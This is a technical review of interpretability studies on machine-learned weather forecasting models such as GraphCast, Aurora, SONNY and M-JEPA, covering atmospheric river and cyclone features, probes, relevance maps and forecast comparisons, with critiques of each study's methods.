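Researchers have no agreed way to outline an atmospheric river. Lopez-Marti and colleagues applied three detection methods, TempestExtremes, PIKART and 350-IVT, to ERA5 and to forecasts for 2020. TempestExtremes applies a fixed threshold to the second derivatives of IVT, so it detects only bands that stand out sharply from their surroundings. PIKART uses a threshold that depends on the large-scale transport.

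| Method | Rivers found | Typical area | Number in longer forecasts, compared with ERA5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempestExtremes | Fewest | Smallest | Increasingly too few |
| PIKART | In between | In between | Increasingly too many |
| 350-IVT | Most | Largest | Increasingly too few |

GraphCast's forecasts contain too many atmospheric rivers or too few, depending on the detection method. Lopez-Marti and colleagues suspect that the moisture transport field becomes smoother at longer lead times, so fewer bands are sharp enough for TempestExtremes to detect. PIKART uses a relative threshold, which is less affected by the smoothing, and may count the pieces of a fragmented band as separate rivers.

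Disagreement about a river's edges also limits how well any feature can score. A river 400 km wide is only about four mesh nodes across. If a feature marks exactly those four nodes along the whole river, but the labeller's outline is one node narrower on each side, the feature covers twice the labelled area and its F1 is 0.67. A modest score for a river feature may therefore partly reflect disagreement about width.

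### Two river features and one channel

MacMillan and Ouellette searched for atmospheric river features the same way they searched for cyclone features. In their main autoencoder, feature 1006 had the highest F1 and feature 1820 the second highest. They examined 1820 more closely because the highest-scoring features were active much more sparsely. A sparse feature can score well by being active only in a river's core, so 1820 may better capture a river's full extent.

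MacMillan and Ouellette's example is a "Pineapple Express" of February 2019, an atmospheric river that brought moist air from around Hawaii to the US West Coast. Feature 1820 was strongly active where integrated vapor transport (IVT) was high. They also mapped the total water in the air column to show that the feature doesn't simply respond to moisture. The example supports this, but it is one event and they compared the maps by eye. A correlation with IVT over many dates, among places with equal moisture, would be more convincing.

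Averaged over three years, feature 1820 also matched the map of where atmospheric rivers occur, but so did channel 325, one of the most informative single channels. A long-term average mostly shows which regions have many atmospheric rivers, so a signal that tracks moist air over those oceans could match the map without detecting individual rivers.

The river features scored lower than the best cyclone features, but the best single channel scored much higher for rivers (0.30) than for cyclones (0.01). For rivers, that channel also scored higher than the best feature from one of the autoencoders. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the channel does well because rivers correlate strongly with water vapour.

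The rarity of cyclones could account for much of that gap. If rivers cover 5% of the mesh, and a channel that responds to moist air flags 80% of the river nodes and 20% of the others, its F1 for rivers is 0.29. At the same hit and false-alarm rates, the F1 for cyclones would be below 0.001. The river channel may therefore be no more specialised than the cyclone channel.

Dictionary size made no clear difference for atmospheric rivers, so the larger autoencoders don't seem to split them into regional types, though they may split cyclones this way. Even the smallest dictionary may already split rivers, however. Combining several river features in one probe would help settle this, because the probe would detect rivers much better than any single feature if each feature covered a different part or type of river.

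### Intensity and depth

According to Liu and colleagues, *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (Mathai, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) found sparse-autoencoder features that track the intensity of atmospheric rivers as an internal variable and persist across the processor's layers.

Tracking intensity is a stronger result than marking location, because a simple feature could locate rivers by adding moisture and wind, whereas IVT multiplies them. The table below illustrates this with a weighted sum and made-up values for a single level.

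| Air | Moisture (g/kg) | Wind (m/s) | Moisture × wind | Moisture + 0.35 × wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm tropical air | 15 | 2 | 30 | 15.7 |
| Dry jet | 1 | 40 | 40 | 15.0 |
| Moist, slower river | 14 | 15 | 210 | 19.3 |
| Drier, faster river | 8 | 30 | 240 | 18.5 |

A threshold of 16 on the sum separates the two rivers from the other two cases, so this feature would have a perfect F1 score. But it ranks the drier river lower, even though that river carries more water. A feature that ranked them correctly would have to depend on something closer to the product.

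GraphCast could have computed that product by the middle of the processor, since its encoder and layers are nonlinear. But the simple sum in the table would also correlate with intensity across many rivers, because stronger rivers tend to be both moister and windier. To show that a feature represents transport, researchers would need to check whether it follows IVT more closely than the best weighted sum of moisture and wind does.

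Persistence through the layers is easier to explain, because the wind and humidity that define an atmospheric river are already in the input. The encoder's representation of a moist band could remain until the last layer even if no layer used it. A randomly initialised GraphCast might also preserve some of this information, so using one as a control would matter more for atmospheric rivers than for a quantity missing from the input.

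Liu and colleagues found similar persistence for cyclones. At each of the 16 layers, the feature that best matched a storm's position also correlated with its pressure structure, with median correlations between 0.38 and 0.74. But the feature is different at each layer, and they point out that such results don't trace how information passes from one layer to the next. They also note that earlier work on GraphCast used only one autoencoder per layer. The river features could be as sensitive to retraining as the cyclone features were.

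A stronger test would be to check whether the river's encoded position moves from its input location toward its forecast location in deeper layers, as Liu and colleagues found for cyclones. A river that drifts sideways at 10 m/s moves 216 km in six hours, about half the width of a 400 km band, so the shift should be easier to see than a slow cyclone's one-node step. If the deeper river features still matched the old position, they would probably be copies of the input.

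### How well GraphCast forecasts rivers

Lam and colleagues tested IVT forecasts over the eastern Pacific and coastal North America from October to April, when atmospheric rivers are most common there. GraphCast improved on ECMWF's physical model by 25% at short lead times and by 10% at longer ones.

The global comparison by Lopez-Marti and colleagues was less favourable. They tested GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same physical model for 2020, at lead times of one to ten days. The learned models' typical errors in IVT were similar to or slightly smaller than the physical model's, with the clearest advantage in the tropics and at short lead times. All three models underestimated the highest IVT values, but the physical model came closer to ERA5's distribution.

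Which model located the rivers themselves most accurately depended on the detection method, and none led consistently. With PIKART, which has the strictest criteria for a river's shape, the physical model did relatively better, especially in the middle latitudes in the first days of the forecast. The comparison used ERA5 as the truth, and the learned models had trained on earlier years of ERA5, so any bias in the reference probably favoured them.

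Lopez-Marti and colleagues also studied the atmospheric river that accompanied Storm Dennis in February 2020, when the UK had its third-highest daily rainfall on record. All three models forecast the river's main structure up to five days ahead, although the learned models made the transport field slightly smoother. Ten days ahead, the predicted river could look entirely different from the real one.

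Other studies point to the same weakness. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) cites work by Swenson and colleagues in which learned models predicted the location of atmospheric rivers and IVT at individual grid points better than physical models did, but made the rivers too small, too weak and too smooth. In Lopez-Marti and colleagues' results, the size error depended on the detection method. Under PIKART the learned models' rivers were up to 9% smaller than ERA5's at day 10, while under TempestExtremes they were slightly larger.

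Smoothing has an especially strong effect on IVT because of the product in its formula. Averages of a product follow

mean(qu) = mean(q) × mean(u) + cov(q, u),

where the covariance, cov(q, u), is positive if moisture and wind rise together, as they do in a river. Suppose a river is equally likely to pass over a town or miss it. With the river, humidity is 10 g/kg and the wind 20 m/s. Without it, they are 4 and 5. The forecasts with the lowest expected squared error are the averages, 7 and 12.5, and their product is 87.5. The average transport is 110, and the real river would carry 200. A network that predicted transport directly would also be too cautious, but GraphCast loses a further 22.5 because it predicts wind and humidity separately.

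Rain forecasts show a similar difference between location and intensity. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) found that GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model predicted the location of rain better than two American physical models, particularly for heavy rain and at longer lead times. At those lead times, however, the learned models predicted too little of the heaviest rain.

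### Clear features and good forecasts

There is little evidence so far that a clear internal feature for a weather phenomenon accompanies better forecasts of it. GraphCast's feature for tropical cyclones is much more distinctive than any single channel, yet the model still forecasts the strongest storms as too weak. Its features for atmospheric rivers have less of an advantage over single channels, and learned models also forecast the strongest rivers as too weak. Training on squared error could cause both biases regardless of how the network represents the weather.

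Two kinds of weather system are also too few to establish a relationship. Comparing rivers with the same initial IVT would be more informative. Researchers could check whether a weak response from the river feature at the first step tends to precede a large forecast error two or three days later, although an unusual river might cause both the weak response and the error.

The main difference from cyclones is that MacMillan and Ouellette did not test by steering whether GraphCast uses what it encodes about atmospheric rivers. They steered only their cyclone feature. Liu and colleagues, summarising earlier work, also mention an intervention for cyclones but not for rivers. Gu and Last, writing a month later, include atmospheric rivers among the hazards that researchers should test next.

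Intervening on a river feature could also help to show what it represents. If strengthening the feature raised both moisture and wind by 10%, moisture transport would rise by 21%. If it raised only moisture by 10%, transport would rise by 10%, and "moist air" would be a better name for the feature than "atmospheric river".

The extra water would also have to come from somewhere. For a column of air, the budget is

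∂W/∂t = E − P − ∇·Q,

where W is the water vapour in the column, E is evaporation, P is precipitation and Q is the transport vector whose length is IVT. (The small amount of water in clouds is left out.) GraphCast predicts everything needed here except evaporation, which researchers would have to estimate. The check would therefore be looser than the test of wind against pressure in Hurricane Ida, but it could still expose a strengthened river that creates water out of nothing.

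## Probes and relevance maps on Aurora and other models

Most of the evidence for weather features in forecasting networks comes from GraphCast, and several of those studies used the same layer. A cyclone feature would be more interesting if models with other designs had one too. Aurora gives some reason to expect this, because it groups weather states in partly the same way as GraphCast, and the forecasts decoded from its successive layers also improve gradually. But neither result shows which weather systems Aurora represents.

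### Land, sea and heat in Aurora's encoder

Richards and Balan (2026), in *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora's Encoder*, trained logistic probes on the output of Aurora's encoder, before it enters the processor layers. The encoder divides the globe into 64,800 patches, each 1° across, and describes the surface of each patch with 512 numbers.

The first probe was trained to distinguish land from sea on three quarters of the globe for a single date, then tested on the remaining quarter, which covers East Asia and Australia. It classified 99.87% of the patches correctly, making about 21 errors in 16,200. Most errors were along coastlines, where patches contain both land and sea.

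The score is weak evidence of what Aurora learned, because a land–sea map is one of its inputs. Richards's blog post about the same experiments, *aurora encoder latent space* (2025), describes the surface input as seven variables at two times, which makes 224 numbers for each patch of 16 grid points. Even a random linear map from 224 numbers to 512 would normally let a linear probe recover all of them, including the land–sea map. Aurora's encoder is more complicated, but an untrained copy, which Richards and Balan did not test, might score nearly as well.

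The other probes looked for extreme heat in Europe. A patch counted as extreme if its temperature exceeded a chosen percentile of the local climate. The data came from ten moments during heatwaves, at 12:00 and 18:00 UTC on five days in June 2019 and July 2022. Richards pooled the patches from all ten, trained each probe on a random 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The published scores imply the following counts for the 2,496 test patches:

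| Threshold | Extreme patches | Found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 1,276 | 1,198 | 97 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| 90th percentile | 400 | 346 | 24 | 0.865 | 0.935 |
| 95th percentile | 214 | 174 | 20 | 0.813 | 0.897 |
| 99th percentile | 71 | 55 | 5 | 0.775 | 0.917 |

Richards and Balan conclude that the encoder underestimates rare extremes. The probe's falling recall doesn't establish this, because recall would fall even if the encoder represented every temperature equally well. The probe classifies a patch as extreme only when the probability exceeds one half. At the 75th percentile, about half the patches are extreme, so slight evidence is enough. At the 99th, only 2.8% are, so the evidence has to favour "extreme" by about 34 to 1. MacMillan and Ouellette avoided this problem on GraphCast by giving the two classes equal total weight in probe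 training.

### What ten samples allow

The sample contains many patches but few weather situations, because it covers only five days. The 71 extreme patches at the 99th percentile are far from independent, since temperatures are similar in neighbouring patches and in the same patch six hours later. Even if they were independent, a recall of 0.775 would have a 95% range of roughly 0.66 to 0.86. The random split also puts close neighbours of most test patches into the training set, so a probe could do well by learning where it was hot on those five days.

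The ten samples are enough to show that a linear probe can find the hot patches within these heatwaves, but not that the same direction in latent space would mark extreme heat in another summer. They are also too few to measure how performance changes with rarity. Training the probe on the 2019 heatwave and testing it on those of 2022 would be stricter and would need no new data. Richards and Balan plan to expand to 200 samples and to look for tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers.

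Their companion study has the same limitation. Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, used ten consecutive states covering two and a half days in July 2024, and recall for extreme heat fell from 95.1% to 79.5%. They added a probe for the K-index, a measure of how favourable the air is for thunderstorms:

K = (T₈₅₀ − T₅₀₀) + D₈₅₀ − (T₇₀₀ − D₇₀₀),

where T is temperature, D is the dew point (the temperature at which the air's moisture would start to condense), and the subscripts are pressure levels in hPa. The index is high when temperature drops quickly with height and the lower air is moist. Recall was 98.2% for the lower threshold, 20, and 92.1% for the higher one, 35.

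The K-index is a more interesting target than land or heat because Aurora doesn't receive it as an input. But Aurora does receive temperature and humidity at the three levels it uses, and the index is a sum of temperatures and dew points, so a probe could compute most of it from the inputs without the encoder.

Richards and Balan also tried to measure how much Aurora relies on each concept. They calculated a score for each patch along the probe's direction, s = w·v/‖w‖, and correlated it with the probe's probability, p = σ(‖w‖s + b). The correlation was 98% for land and sea, and they inferred that the model relies heavily on this distinction. However, p is calculated from s, so the two rise together whatever Aurora does with the information. For a rare concept, p is close to zero at most patches and the correlation drops, which may be why it was only 45% for the higher K-index threshold.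 To measure reliance, they would have to change the latent state and run the rest of the model.

### Seasons and storms in Aurora's processor

In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic examined a deeper part of the network, the narrowest stage of the processor. They used the small version of Aurora, the least accurate of the three public versions according to *Xaurora* (2026).

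They took the latent states over a box covering the United States and summarised each channel by its mean, standard deviation and root mean square over the box. They then calculated principal components across the days of 2005. The first component explained 24.1% of the variance and separated winter from summer. It hardly changed when they resampled the days 1,000 times, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the original.

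For storms, Kasteleyn and Lucic compared 17 days from the 2005 hurricane season when the wind somewhere in the box reached 24 m/s with 30 days when it stayed below about 15 m/s. The two groups did not form separate clusters. They still overlapped when projected onto the line joining their averages, which is the most obvious direction for telling them apart.

Averaging over the box could produce this result even if Aurora represented every storm clearly. Suppose the box covers 100 latent positions, with a storm at four of them. In one channel, the storm adds 5 at each of its four positions, while winter adds 1 everywhere. The box mean then rises by only 0.2 for the storm and by 1 for winter, even though the storm's signal is five times stronger where it occurs.

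The standard deviation should preserve more of it. If the channel normally varies by 1 from place to place, this storm raises the standard deviation to

√(1 + 0.04 × 0.96 × 5²) = 1.4.

A weaker storm that adds only 2 would raise it to 1.07, an increase that ordinary day-to-day variation could easily hide. The summary also discards position, so one compact storm and scattered patches of unusual weather can produce the same value.

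The sample was too small to show that storms are not linearly separable in general. Each day has three numbers for every latent channel, which gives far more dimensions than the 47 days in the comparison. With that many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always split 47 points into any two groups. The finding therefore applies only to the directions that Kasteleyn and Lucic examined, and a probe tested on new days could still find a direction that separates the storms.

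These results are consistent with the cyclone features found in GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder reads one mesh node at a time, so a storm's signal is not averaged with calm weather elsewhere. If they had averaged GraphCast's latent states over a continent, the seasons would probably have dominated in that model too.

### Sparse features in the air-pollution version

Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, trained sparse autoencoders on every processor block of a version of Aurora that Microsoft had fine-tuned to forecast air pollution. The results differ from those on GraphCast. Some features controlled the pollution forecast when the researchers steered them, but they did not correspond cleanly to individual atmospheric processes.

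They also calculated principal components of the encoder's and decoder's latent states. These components mainly followed the weather patterns that Aurora had learned before the extra training, and little in them was specific to chemistry. The forecasts had related weaknesses. Aurora reproduced the basic response of ozone to nitrogen oxides, but it predicted chemically inconsistent combinations of gases, and its predicted wildfire plumes faded towards background levels.

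Hu and colleagues were looking for chemistry, so their results are limited evidence about cyclones or fronts. The results do show that a feature can have a strong causal effect without a clear meaning. GraphCast's grid-locked features are another example, since removing one made the forecast much worse.

### Relevance maps of the Great Storm of 1987

Kasteleyn and Lucic also applied layer-wise relevance propagation to the Great Storm of October 1987, an extratropical cyclone that struck north-west Europe. This method passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. Aurora's attention windows shift between layers, so the researchers had to reverse each shift to keep the relevance in the right place on the map.

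The backward pass started from the latent activations over Europe, not from a forecast variable such as wind speed. The maps therefore show which inputs contributed to Aurora's internal representation of Europe, and only indirectly which ones contributed to its forecast of the storm.

For temperature, wind and sea-level pressure, relevance concentrated at the head of the cyclone and along its fronts. On an ordinary day, 1 January 2020, it followed fixed geography such as Scandinavia. This difference suggests that the maps depend on the weather, although LRP's bias towards large inputs may explain part of the difference.

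Surface wind also contributed to latent features that Kasteleyn and Lucic associate with a pressure of about 150 hPa, roughly 14 km up. They take this as a sign that Aurora has learned how a storm's levels are related. Baño-Medina and colleagues found a similar connection in SFNO between wind near the surface and conditions high in the atmosphere, but suspected a spurious correlation. Neither group tested its interpretation. One possible test would be to change the upper-level input and compare the network's response with that of a physical model.

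### The masking test

To check that the relevant inputs mattered, Kasteleyn and Lucic masked the 1% of grid points with the highest relevance in the North Atlantic sector and measured how much Aurora's pressure forecast for Europe changed. They compared this with masking a random 1%:

D = MSE(relevant points masked, original forecast) / MSE(random points masked, original forecast).

The two errors were 5.30 × 10⁴ and 1.60 × 10⁴, a ratio of 3.31. If the pressures are in pascals, as in ERA5, taking square roots gives a typical change of 2.3 hPa with the relevant points masked and 1.3 hPa with the random ones masked, a ratio of about 1.8.

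This is better evidence than the maps alone, but the random control was easy to beat. The sector extends west to 60° W, and only about 38% of its grid points lie in the European region where the damage is measured. If masking has an effect only inside that region and all the relevant points lie there, location alone would give a ratio of 1/0.38, or about 2.6.

Clustering could also increase the ratio. Aurora can partly fill in an isolated missing point from its neighbours, but filling in a whole missing piece of a front is harder. Masking random compact areas within Europe would control for both effects. Masking the points with the lowest pressure or strongest wind would also help, since a relevance map is useful only if it identifies important points better than a weather map does.

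The test covers one storm and uses the small model, and Kasteleyn and Lucic list both as limitations. They propose labelling storms by vorticity as well as wind speed, to distinguish rotating systems from brief gusts.

### A nonlinear autoencoder on SONNY

*Beyond Linear Superposition*, a May 2026 preprint by Minjong Cheon, applies an autoencoder to SONNY rather than to GraphCast or Aurora. SONNY is a transformer with 20.5 million weights and a 1.5° grid. Cheon designed it, as described in *Sonny* (2026), so that a research group could train it on a single graphics processor in about five and a half days. One part of the network first processes the winds and pressure, and a wider part then adds temperature and humidity.

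Cheon trained the autoencoder on SONNY's final processor block, using 500 days from 2016 and 2017. It describes each vector of 384 numbers with a dictionary of 1,024 features. In an ordinary version, a feature's activation is zero if its weighted sum h is negative and equal to h otherwise. Cheon replaced this fixed rule with

zⱼ = φⱼ(hⱼ),

where φⱼ is a smooth curve that each feature learns for itself by adjusting nine control points. The curve can rise slowly and then steeply, or level off at high values. The idea is that weather often behaves this way, with a blocking high either established or not.

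| | Learned curves | Ordinary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary in use | 95.2% | 55.5% |
| Variance explained | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Median correlation between features over Europe | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Days on which the median feature was active, out of 53 | 51 | 1 |

The learned curves used far more of the dictionary, although the reconstruction was slightly less accurate. Part of that difference in use may come from how Cheon counted. An ordinary feature counted as in use if it ever fired, whereas a feature with a learned curve counted if its largest control point exceeded 1.4. That threshold depends on the curve's shape, not on how often the feature responds to real weather. The count of active days is more direct, but a smooth curve need not be exactly zero anywhere, so a feature with a learned curve may count as active more easily.

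Cheon's baseline, the ordinary version, was also weak because it had nothing like the term in MacMillan and Ouellette's loss that revives dead features. The comparison shows that learned curves help prevent dead features, but a simpler remedy might have worked as well.

The title also suggests a bigger change than the method makes. The reconstruction is still a weighted sum of fixed feature directions. Cheon notes that a jet stream's displacement depends on direction and curvature as much as on amplitude, but a learned curve adjusts only the amplitude of each feature.

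### The heatwave feature and the typhoon feature

Feature 590 was most active over western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave. Four of Richards and Balan's ten samples come from the following two days. The ordinary autoencoder's closest matching feature was centred 51° away, over the Middle East. Cheon attributes the difference to the learned curve, which stays near zero in normal conditions and rises sharply during blocking. But an ordinary feature can also stay inactive below a threshold, because its weighted sum includes an adjustable offset, so only the curved rise is new. Retraining both autoencoders several times would show whether the ordinary one consistently misses this feature or missed it only in this run.

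Feature 831 followed typhoons in the western Pacific and peaked on 14 September 2018, when Typhoon Mangkhut was at Category 5. The ordinary autoencoder did equally well in this case, and the best feature from each autoencoder was within 3° of the storm's centre. This supports the GraphCast results, since a second network of a different design also has a feature that responds to tropical cyclones. The support is modest because Cheon selected the best cases and did not calculate an F1 score against labelled cyclones.

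For the steering test, Cheon added the heatwave feature's direction to the latent state,

x′ = x + αd₅₉₀,

and let SONNY finish a 24-hour forecast. The test used five days of the June 2019 heatwave. At α = 2, the average temperature over Europe rose by 1.42 °C, with increases above 3 °C in parts of France and Iberia and almost no change elsewhere. The height of the 500 hPa surface changed as well, and sea-level pressure fell, as it often does over hot ground.

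The temperature rose in nearly perfect proportion to α, from which Cheon infers that the feature encodes heatwave intensity on a continuous scale. However, the intervention was in SONNY's last processor block, with only the output stage after it. Almost any direction that affects temperature would probably give a nearly straight line there, so steering in random directions would be an important control. Cheon also doesn't say whether the intervention applied to every patch or only to those in Europe. If it applied only in Europe, the lack of change elsewhere would follow from the set-up.

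Cheon writes in the abstract that steering confirmed the typhoon feature, but reports steering only the heatwave feature. SONNY therefore adds a second example of a feature that responds to tropical cyclones, but no causal test of it.

Cheon also looked for the origins of feature 590 and found two features in the first block that correlated with it at 0.90 and −0.90. Cheon describes them as a circuit in which one excites the heatwave feature and the other inhibits it. But the 500 days cover all seasons, so features that only follow the seasonal cycle could produce the same correlations. This is the first explanation to rule out, because the seasonal cycle dominated Aurora's averaged latent states.

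### Probing a model for its own inputs

In the August preprint *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm*, Anirudh, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026) probed their model, M-JEPA, for information about rain, which it had never received as an input. M-JEPA covers the South Asian monsoon region and is self-supervised, meaning that it learns without labels. It encodes each day's weather as a latent state and learns to predict the latent states of the following days.

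M-JEPA receives outgoing longwave radiation, which indicates deep clouds, along with humidity, two wind components and geopotential at 850 hPa. Its window follows a tracked cluster of storms. The probes average the latent state over this window, as Kasteleyn and Lucic did over their box, but here the storms stay centered and the average dilutes their signal less.

Anirudh and colleagues first asked how the latent state stores the five inputs. They trained a linear probe to predict the average of each input, and then a small neural network that could also find nonlinear relationships. They scored both by R², the share of variation the probe explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse than that.

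| Quantity | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity | 0.697 | 0.644 |
| Eastward wind | 0.668 | 0.642 |
| Northward wind | 0.679 | 0.668 |
| Geopotential | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| Longwave radiation (smoothed) | 0.744 | 0.763 |

When a linear probe fails, the information may be missing or may need a nonlinear transformation to extract, and a nonlinear probe helps to decide which. *Hyperspectral Variational Autoencoders for Joint Data Compression and Component Extraction* (2025) uses this two-step procedure on compressed satellite data. In M-JEPA, the nonlinear probe gained at most 0.02 over the linear one, so Anirudh and colleagues conclude that the latent state stores these quantities in linear form.

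The conclusion is plausible, but the humidity result shows a limit of the test. A neural network probe can represent the same function as a linear probe, so with enough data it should never do clearly worse. It did worse on humidity, probably because it had too little data and overfitted. It may also have missed nonlinear information that a larger dataset would reveal.

### Recovering rain

For rain, a linear probe estimated the average rainfall on each future day from the latent state that M-JEPA predicted for that day, up to seven days ahead. One control used the same kind of probe, trained on the present state. The two probes would score the same if the predicted states only repeated the present. A second control used an untrained network of the same design.

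| Days ahead | Predicted state | Present state | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.261 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.105 | −0.034 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.169 | 0.086 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.145 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| All seven days | 0.174 | 0.084 | 0.049 |

The predicted state did better than the present state at every lead time. The margin over all seven days was 0.090, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.011 to 0.178, but only the first day had an individual interval that excluded zero. The predicted states explain a modest share of the variation in rainfall, about 17%. Anirudh and colleagues conclude that M-JEPA is forecasting and not just re-encoding the present.

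The predicted state could also do better than the present state because it includes the recent trend. M-JEPA encodes each day separately and predicts from the last five days, but the present-state probe uses only the last day's encoding. A probe given all five days would be a fairer control. The predicted state is calculated only from those five days, so it cannot contain more information than they do, but it could make that information easier for a probe to extract.

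The untrained network serves as a control, which many studies of larger models lack. One day ahead, training raised R² from 0.04 to about 0.34. Seven days ahead, the probe on the untrained network reached 0.10, about the same as the present-state probe on the trained one. Much of what a probe finds at that range may come from slow, seasonal changes in rainfall that even random weights preserve.

Anirudh and colleagues also trained the same design on rainfall alone, and its error in probabilistic rain forecasts was 36% higher (7.52 against 5.54 mm per day). They take this as evidence that the model learns more from cloud, wind and humidity than from rain. But gaps in the rainfall data left that version with only 226 training windows, compared with 3,885, and they scored it on 118 test windows instead of 337. Training M-JEPA on 226 windows of its usual inputs, and scoring both versions on the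 same 118 test windows, would separate the effect of the variables from the effect of the amount of data.
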